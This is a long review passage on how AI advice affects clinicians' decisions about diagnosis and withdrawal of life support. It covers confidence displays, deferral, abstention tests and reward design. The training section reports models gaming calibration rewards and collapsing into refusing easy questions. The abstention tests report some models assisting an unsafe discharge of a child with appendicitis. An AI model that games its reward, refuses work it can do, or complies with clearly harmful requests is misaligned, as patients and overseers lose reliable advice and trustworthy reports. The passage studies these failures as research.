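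In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians with and without AI. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, the gain and the loss would cancel out if about one case in five came with biased predictions and the rest came with standard ones.

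The researchers also tested image-based explanations. With these, the standard model added 4.4 points and the biased one subtracted 9.1. The explanations seemed to help a little with both models, but they left most of the biased model's harm in place, and their 2.3-point gain with that model was not statistically significant (the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2).

A small study published in July 2026 shows that the effect of wrong advice depends on the type of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten mammogram readers judged a set of cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. In the 14 where it raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have examined the false alarms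 and dismissed many of them, but when the tool missed a cancer they had no alarm to examine. An assistant that leaves a favourable sign out of its summary of a comatose patient could do harm in the same way.

### Why the results differ

Whether doctors follow wrong advice depends partly on what they can check it against. The clinicians in the antibiotic study had patient data and a national decision aid, and many were infection specialists. The physicians in the invented-disease experiment had only a label and a series of outcomes. The case of a comatose patient with two confirmed signs of a poor outcome is more like the antibiotic study, because a doctor can compare the assistant's estimate with the guideline. The case of a patient with an indeterminate prognosis is closer to the invented-disease experiment.

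This may also explain why expertise helps in some experiments and not in others. Gaube and colleagues found that 42% of the internal and emergency medicine doctors they tested got the diagnosis wrong every time they received wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. In a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians remained accurate despite bad AI advice about skin disease, while medical students yielded to it more often, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But a review of 45 studies, Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found inconsistent evidence on whether experienced clinicians gain less from AI support. Expertise protects doctors if they have learned from cases in which they found out the truth. Doctors who specialize in coma after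 cardiac arrest often didn't find out, because many of their patients died after life support was withdrawn.

Whether doctors form their own view first also seems to matter. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin disease study, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making up their minds. Huang and colleagues asked for the physician's own estimate first and found that physicians trusted the AI too little. They used the same order for the dipstick, so it can't explain the 41% gap between the AI and the dipstick. Still, a doctor who has already committed to an answer may reject good advice as well as bad. Whether a hospital should want doctors to answer first depends on how often the assistant is right when the doctor is wrong, and nobody can measure this for withdrawn patients.

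Time pressure may make doctors more likely to follow wrong advice, but none of these experiments varied it, and comparing them shows no simple pattern. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed planted errors, while the British clinicians took about two and a half minutes and ignored many. Time might matter more on a busy ward, where doctors don't have a quiet hour set aside for six patients.

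Longer explanations are no substitute for any of this. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, because the wrong answers came with equally persuasive reasons. Per 100 decisions, explanations therefore prevented about 4.6 mistakes and caused about 1.3. They are worth having unless the mistakes they cause are, on average, more than about three and a half times as bad as those they prevent. That may be the case in decisions about life support, where a 1% threshold for withdrawal treats a wrongful withdrawal as 99 times as bad as a futile continuation.

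Researchers have begun to test remedies on doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, tests a prompt to think again.

### The need for a known answer

All the experiments with planted errors depend on cases with a known right answer. Qazi and colleagues used a scoring rubric that experts had validated, and Vinas, Blanco and Matute set the recovery rates themselves. Nobody can know the right answer for a patient whose life support doctors withdrew, so a researcher could not be sure that an estimate planted in that patient's file was wrong.

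A trial could use the files of patients who stayed on life support and recovered. Doctors would see each file as it was three days after the cardiac arrest and say whether they would continue life support. Some files would include a falsely low estimate of the patient's chance of recovery. The experts whom Elmer and colleagues recruited did not give a low chance to any of the 30 patients whose recovery was concealed from them, but they had seen records of the whole hospital stay and had not been shown an assistant's estimate of 1%. Even a well-designed trial of this kind would leave out the sort of patient from whom every doctor withdraws life support.

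Researchers could also measure influence without deciding who is right, by showing doctors the same file with an estimate of 0.5%, 3% or 10%, chosen at random, and recording how far the doctors' own estimates and decisions move. Huang and colleagues did something similar. They had fixed the AI tool's accuracy in advance, so they could say how far the physicians should have moved. Nobody knows the assistant's accuracy for patients whose life support was withdrawn. The experiment could therefore show that the assistant's estimate determines who stays on the ventilator, but not whether the doctors were wrong to follow it.

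## Experiments on showing confidence and withholding advice

Most of the doctors in those experiments saw a recommendation with little or no sign of how much to trust it. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Developers can change this by showing a confidence signal with each recommendation, or by withholding recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Either approach works only if it makes doctors rely less on wrong advice without making them reject correct advice.

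### A confidence signal for each case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tests a colour-coded confidence signal. The physicians use ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contain errors in three of the six cases. The treated group sees the signal for each case, along with the model's baseline accuracy.

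Because half the advice is wrong, distrust pays off more in this trial than it would in a hospital. Suppose the signal raises accuracy by $g$ points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by $l$ points when the advice is correct. If a share $e$ of the advice is wrong, the average change is

$$e\,g-(1-e)\,l .$$

The signal helps if $g$ is larger than $l$ when half the advice is wrong, but $g$ has to be more than 19 times $l$ when only 5% is wrong. A higher average score over six such cases would therefore be little evidence that the signal helps in a hospital, unless its effects on wrong and on correct advice are known separately.

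How developers produce the confidence signal also matters. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) considers a model that answers questions about medical images and rates its own confidence from 1 to 10, so that the software can hide answers rated below, say, 6. A self-rating made beforehand can't flag an error that researchers insert afterwards. A person or another model has to rate the altered text, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than one of the model's own mistakes, which often come with coherent reasoning.

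People can know a system's baseline accuracy and still use it poorly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

The evidence on case-by-case signals of the AI's confidence is also discouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers in a question-answering task. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording in an earlier experiment made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not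 change how much people said they relied on the AI.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked AI outlines of the disease on MRI scans. Displaying the AI's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened each review by about seven seconds. These changes are good if the display directed the physicians' attention to the doubtful parts of the image, but they could also mean that the physicians checked less.

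### What to show when accuracy is unknown

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites evidence that people are swayed more by the accuracy they have observed in an AI than by its stated confidence. Doctors who withdraw life support never see what would have happened had they continued it, so they can't observe the AI's accuracy, and developers have no baseline accuracy to display.

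Quoting a model's accuracy among patients who stayed on life support would be misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten coma models that could all have received the same green label for accuracy on those patients, although the models disagreed widely about the patients whose support doctors withdrew. Giving each case its own colour has the same weakness.

An assistant could show other information for the comatose patient with the 3% estimate. The figures in the first two rows come from the earlier example of 1,000 similar patients, and the third row is invented.

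| Display | What the doctor would read | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.6% if none of the withdrawn patients would have recovered, 3% if they would have done as well as the rest | Which assumption is closer to the truth |
| Comparable patients | 200 stayed on support and 6 recovered; 800 have no known outcome | Whether the 200 resemble the 800 |
| Expert disagreement | One of three experts put the chance at 1% or more | Whether that expert is right |

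The number of comparable patients is probably the best place to start when showing confidence, because a percentage alone hides it. If none of 20 patients recovered, that is compatible with a true chance of recovery of up to about 14%. If none of 413 did, the upper limit is about 0.7%. Formal guarantees don't remove this problem. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the best-known guarantee of conformal prediction holds for a calibration set of any size, which may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on one that is too small.

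Conformal prediction can also give the doctor a set of possible answers instead of a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a set is not well defined. If the only possible answers are "will recover" and "won't recover", an uncertain set contains both, which amounts to deferring to the doctor.

Disagreement among experts, which was common in the cases Elmer and colleagues studied, is a good reason to wait and repeat the tests. Agreement is weaker evidence for withdrawing life support, because the experts learned from the same incomplete outcome data.

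None of these displays lets a doctor pick out the wrong estimates, so they can at most make doctors more cautious about low estimates in general. In diagnosis, such indiscriminate caution leads doctors to disregard good advice. It does less harm in decisions about life support because doctors can still withdraw support later, although longer intensive care burdens the patient and the family.

### What people do when an AI defers

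The formal rules for deferral assume that a doctor who receives a deferred case decides as if there were no AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 198 lay people, who each looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. The experiment varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they were told its prediction.

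People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, a correct prediction on its own added 5.1 points and a wrong one subtracted 8.7, so showing predictions would raise accuracy only if more than about 63% of them were correct. The model was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred.

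The loss from wrong predictions was larger because people and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so they had little to gain from its predictions. They were close to guessing on the photographs it got wrong, which made them easier to mislead. Doctors and an assistant that learned from the same hospital's outcomes could well struggle with the same cases.

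Clinicians reacted differently to deferral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, an AI scored the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinicians chose treatments. One group saw all the scores. For the other, the software replaced every wrong score, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold a score:

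| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They seem to have read "the model defers" as "probably not", even though each had ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Alternatively, the remaining scores may have drawn their attention to the other two diseases. The participants in Bondi's experiment had only one question to answer, so nothing else on the screen could distract them.

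Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool accounted for most of the rise in missed treatments. Their rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points among those who had used one. That suggests training might help, but the group that had used a tool was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between the results with and without AI. It can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because they saw their cases in the same order.

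In this experiment, the researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, an advantage no real system has. A real system would leave some wrong scores on the screen and hide more of the correct ones.

If an assistant estimates a comatose patient's risk of kidney failure and another cardiac arrest but withholds an estimate of brain recovery, doctors might make the same mistake and take the missing estimate as a bad sign. It would be safer for the assistant to state which question is still open and what to do in the meantime, for example, "No estimate of recovery is possible yet. Continue support and repeat the EEG tomorrow." That wording would need to be tested separately on doctors.

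### Suppressing uncertain predictions in a simulation

Another approach hides doubtful predictions, so the clinician doesn't have to interpret a deferral. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and from MIMIC, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. A second model, the auditor, flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the software suppressed them.

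Brown and colleagues simulated the clinicians. They took the decisions in the records as the clinicians' own views and wrote rules for how the advice would change those views. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it described the patient as sicker than they had thought. They always accepted such a prediction for older patients and those with complex illnesses or severe complaints, and did so 20% of the time for everyone else.

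The simulation covered two tasks. At triage, the aim was to predict death or transfer to intensive care, and at discharge, a return to the emergency department within 30 days. These are the AUCs with a realistic model and three ways of suppressing its predictions:

| Task and records | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
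| Triage, MIMIC | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, MIMIC | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

Withholding advice mainly moved the results back towards what the clinicians achieved alone. This helped at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, but discarded useful advice at triage, where they were worse. A hospital therefore has to know who is better at a task before it can tell whether withholding advice will help, and it doesn't know this for withdrawal of life support.

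The simulation also assumes that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would have without an AI, but the experiment with 259 clinicians contradicted this. Brown and colleagues say they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert. Doctors who learn that the software hides its doubtful predictions may trust the visible ones too much.

With life support, the auditor could do harm in another way. If its developers count every death after withdrawal as a failure to recover, optimistic estimates for those patients will look wrong and pessimistic ones will look correct. The auditor would then learn to suppress optimistic estimates and let pessimistic ones through.

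### Showing advice only where it helps

Suppression by uncertainty ignores how people respond to the advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, make that response the basis of the decision. For cases with features $x$, let $r_0(x)$ be people's error rate without the advice and $r_1(x)$ their error rate with it. The value of showing the advice is

$$\text{VoI}(x)=r_0(x)-r_1(x).$$

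If people get 30% of such cases wrong alone and 20% wrong with advice, the value of the advice is 10 percentage points. If they get 35% wrong with advice, its value is −5 points and the software should withhold it, however confident the model is. If the software can only show advice a limited number of times, the best policy is to show it in the cases where its value is positive and highest.

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested the policy by computer on judgements people had already made. In one test, people had sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones. They were right about 79% of the time alone but only 76% with a model's help. The learned policy reached about 81% when it could show help for at most 30% of the emails. A rule that showed help for the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none, because uncertainty indicates how hard a case is, not whether the advice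 will improve the decision.

The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 545 people, none recruited as clinicians. In a task with blurry images, people were right 80% of the time if the policy decided when to show help, and 77% if they decided for themselves. Accuracy in the email task did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but only 85% when the policy showed it unasked. A doctor may likewise discount a warning they didn't ask for.

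The method requires cases that have a known correct answer and that some people have judged with the advice and others without it. Developers could collect such cases for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The method also assumes that showing the advice doesn't change the correct answer, so it can't be used for self-fulfilling predictions, such as a low estimate of a patient's chance of recovery.

Other researchers have proposed using the clinician's uncertainty, rather than the model's, to decide when to show AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve performance on average. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice did harm. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making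 in mammography screening*, using the AI only in the radiologists' uncertain cases gave an AUC of 0.843, only slightly higher than the 0.840 with AI throughout. The AUC without AI was 0.830. To apply this rule, the software has to collect the clinician's own assessment before it shows anything.

### Asking for the doctor's judgement first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis at the start. The others wrote down their own answers first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their answers, which they could revise.

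| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, before any AI | 75% | – |
| Own judgement first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

Physicians did better than with unaided judgement whether they saw the AI's answer first or judged the case first, and the 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, which could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

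The trial doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safe. The AI scored 87% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so anything that made physicians rely on it more was likely to raise their scores. Among physicians who judged first, the AI's advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice resist good advice as well as bad. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept 487 of 569 correct decisions (86%) when the AI's advice was wrong. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their minds in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Overall, the advice corrected 139 decisions and made 82 correct ones wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had judged first felt more confident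 when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the decision over to the other.

For withdrawal of life support, asking for the doctor's judgement before showing the estimate also gives the hospital a record of that judgement. The hospital can then count how often the estimate changed a plan to continue into a plan to withdraw.

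The software should withhold the clinician's first judgement from the model until the model has produced its own. In 58 cases examined by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it worked alone and 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's answers, even though the prompt told it to analyse the case independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found a similar effect in 21 versions of eight models. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. A doctor who shares an opinion first may therefore get the same opinion back and take it for an independent one.

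A doctor could record an estimate of the comatose patient's chance of recovery and a plan before opening the assistant. The extra minute this takes is negligible in a decision about life support. If the plan is "continue for 48 hours and repeat the EEG", the doctor is less likely to end treatment that afternoon after seeing the assistant's estimate of 0.5%. But if the doctor has written "no chance", a more hopeful estimate from the assistant may come too late to change the decision.

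## Testing and training language models to ask, abstain and defer

A language model can state its confidence, ask for a missing test or hand a case to a doctor. To train it to do these things at the right moments, or to test whether it does, developers need cases where the right response is known.

### A test with three choices

In October 2026, Yang and Wu tested how models choose between diagnosing, asking and deferring. They showed the models 50 synthetic patients with known diagnoses, each at four stages, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed. In each of the 200 resulting cases, the model had to give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician, without knowing how much evidence was still hidden. If it asked, it could pick one hidden item and see the answer from the patient's record, but it then had to diagnose or defer.

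Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 states. Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen still asked for more evidence in half the cases where it already had all of it. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because the researchers turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models at their default settings.

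Asking the right question mattered less than one might expect. In 105 states, Qwen asked while something was still hidden. It then reached a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time with the item it had chosen and 38.1% with an item chosen at random, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two choices:

| Qwen's final result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
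|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra choice reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by only two. Whether that is a bad trade depends on whether a doctor should have taken over the cases left without a diagnosis. Yang and Wu acknowledge that there is no clinically validated label for when deferral is right, so they counted deferral as neither correct nor incorrect.

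### Questions with no right answer

One way to create a case in which abstaining is clearly correct is to take a multiple-choice question and delete the right option. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, did this to half of 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and told the models they could abstain. They also used 861 health conversations and 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model committed itself when it should have held back, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that encouraged caution:

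| Model | Exam questions without a right option | Health conversations | Provocative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 / 42 | 21 / 16 | 74 / 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 / 65 | 25 / 19 | 59 / 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 / 29 | 24 / 16 | 90 / 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 / 48 | 34 / 28 | 77 / 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 / 53 | 45 / 38 | 91 / 82 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the provocative requests, so a hospital can't use an exam-style test to predict how a model will respond to a doctor's request. In one request, the user wanted notes discharging a five-year-old with oral antibiotics despite clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts.

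The cautious prompt left most of the problem unsolved, but it is still worth using. Excluding Grok 3, it lowered the models' accuracy on questions that did have a right answer by an average of only one percentage point.

The models were best at holding back when the danger was obvious. When conversations lacked information, the models answered too soon in 5% to 36% of cases that described something urgent, and in 73% to 96% of cases where nothing looked alarming. A coma patient's file that lacks an EEG could easily belong to the group where nothing looks alarming.

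Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, also deleted the right answers and found that models rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that most models become measurably less certain when "abstain" is one of the options. This is a reason to offer the option explicitly, although it doesn't mean a model will choose it in the right cases.

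Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. But a model could get a perfect score by detecting when none of four options fits, and still fail to account for the fact that nobody knows how withdrawn patients would have fared.

### Confidence that doesn't follow the case

On general questions, newer models are better at judging their own accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.251 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

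The medical results are less reassuring. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in a diagnosis from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2 and hardly changed between cases dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard. When the models gave the top rating, they agreed with the dermatologists between 47% and 67% of the time. A rule that hides answers below a certain confidence would be nearly useless with such ratings.

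A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about one group of patients. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are few, but Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that the reliability of models' uncertainty estimates depends on the medical specialty and the type of question. Maximin Lange, a researcher interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), described models giving unfamiliar patients the same numerical confidence as textbook cases.

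### Harm from advice and from its absence

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured harm more directly. They used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm of taking them wrongly or leaving them out. The researchers then tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer.

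Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. An assistant that always abstained would therefore have been more dangerous in these cases than any of the models, unless a doctor supplied the missing advice.

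These were mostly outpatient problems, and the harm is what specialists expected rather than what happened to patients.

### Rewards for abstaining and for honest probabilities

Developers can change this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program or a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than abstaining, so the model learns to guess.

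Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $k$ and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The threshold is 50% with $k=1$, 90% with $k=9$ and 99% with $k=99$. The 99% threshold matches the 1% threshold for life support. If abstaining means continuing treatment for now, the model should answer "will not recover" only when it is more than 99% sure.

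This reward builds one threshold into the model. A probability is more flexible, because each hospital can apply its own threshold later. To make the model report its probability honestly, developers can use the Brier score as a penalty. If the true chance of recovery is $p$ and the model reports $q$, its average reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the reward is highest when $q=p$. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.17 for reporting 10% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. A scoring rule that makes the honest probability the best reply is called proper.

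A proper scoring rule can still favour bad answers when the model chooses both the answer and its confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets no Brier penalty if the model reports 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

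The logarithmic score is also proper, but when the bonus is added to it, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence earns zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit badly designed rewards through their stated confidence on practical datasets. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid the problem by fixing the answer first and using the logarithmic score to train only the confidence.

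### What the reward teaches when outcomes are erased

All these rewards require someone to know whether the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can work with only the result of the choice that was made. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of sending a message to one department, which shows whether that department was the right one but not which other would have been. Withdrawal of life support is a harder case because, once the patient dies, no one can find out whether they would have recovered, which is what the model is supposed to learn to predict.

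Take 1,000 comatose patients with the same record and a true recovery chance of 20% if all stayed on support. Doctors withdraw support from half of them regardless of their prospects. Of the 500 who stay on support, 100 recover. If the developers code the 500 deaths after withdrawal as non-recovery, the training data contain 100 recoveries in 1,000 patients, or 10%. These are the average penalties for different reports:

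| Reported chance of recovery | If the true outcomes were known | With deaths coded as non-recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (true) | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An answer of 10% now scores best, and the true answer scores no better than an answer of 0%. The scoring rule is working as designed, but it rewards an honest forecast of what will be recorded, so more training or a more capable model would only bring the answer closer to 10%. A calibration test on the same records would not reveal the error either, because the model predicts 10% and 10% of the patients have a recorded recovery.

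If doctors withdraw support from a share $w$ of such patients, the best-rewarded answer is $(1-w)\times 20\%$. A model trained at a hospital that withdraws support from 80% of them would learn to report 4%, while one trained where nobody withdraws support would learn to report 20%, even though the patients are identical.

The reward for abstaining fails too. With $k=9$, a model that knew the true 80% chance of non-recovery would abstain, because answering would earn $0.8-9\times0.2=-1$ on average. If doctors had withdrawn support from 60% of the patients, the records would show 92% of patients not recovering. Answering "will not recover" would then earn $0.92-9\times0.08=+0.2$ on average, so training would teach the model to answer.

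A language model may be especially prone to learning to predict withdrawal of life support instead of the patient's capacity to recover, because it reads the notes as well as the measurements. If "family meeting tomorrow" often comes before a withdrawal, training rewards the model for lowering the estimated chance of recovery towards zero for any patient with that note, whatever the state of the patient's brain.

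Leaving out the withdrawn patients would give the correct 20% here, but only because the doctors in the example ignored prognosis.

### What training has achieved

Where the answers are known, rewarding calibration works well. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

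| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on whether its answers were right was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if its stated confidence were always near 100%. Adding the Brier term greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But on other tasks, stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, which is far too imprecise for a decision that depends on whether a probability is above or below 1%.

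Some evidence suggests that the skill transfers to medicine. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions and report that its better calibration carried over, without further training, to common-sense questions and to MedQA, the exam-style medical questions. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of reward for a clinical decision agent, and *CARE* (2026) rewards matching confidence for questions about medical images. All of this work relies on an answer key. It suggests that a model can learn to recognise when it doesn't know a medical fact, which is a different skill from recognising that the records can't contain the answer.

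Rewarding abstention directly has proved riskier. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mix of easy and hard general-knowledge questions, using the reward that penalizes wrong answers. On 500 easy questions, the typical probability that the smaller model would answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

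The collapse happens because answering every question in such a mix loses points, so refusing them all scores better. The model learns to refuse the hard questions, and because it uses much of the same internal machinery for all questions, it starts refusing the easy ones too. Once it has almost stopped answering, it rarely earns the rewards that could train it to answer again. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, weakens at the same time. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the collapse looks like progress on the developers' graphs. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

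Che and colleagues also show that a common training method, which rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, can cancel the chosen penalty once answers become rare. The effective $k$ is then 1, so a developer who set $k=99$ for life support could end up training towards a 50% threshold.

*KARL* (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards suppress abstention altogether, while fixed rewards of 1, −1 and 0 make models abstain too much early in training and then stop learning. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, lowering it when the model abstains too often. *TIAR* (2026) sets that reward at $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed. These fixes depend on knowing how often the model succeeds, which nobody knows for withdrawn patients.

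Che and colleagues recommend a simpler design. The model always answers and reports its confidence, training rewards both accuracy and calibration, and the software applies the threshold only when the assistant is in use. In their experiments, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence that a model states in words. The design also lets a hospital change the threshold without retraining the model.

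### Substitutes for the missing outcome

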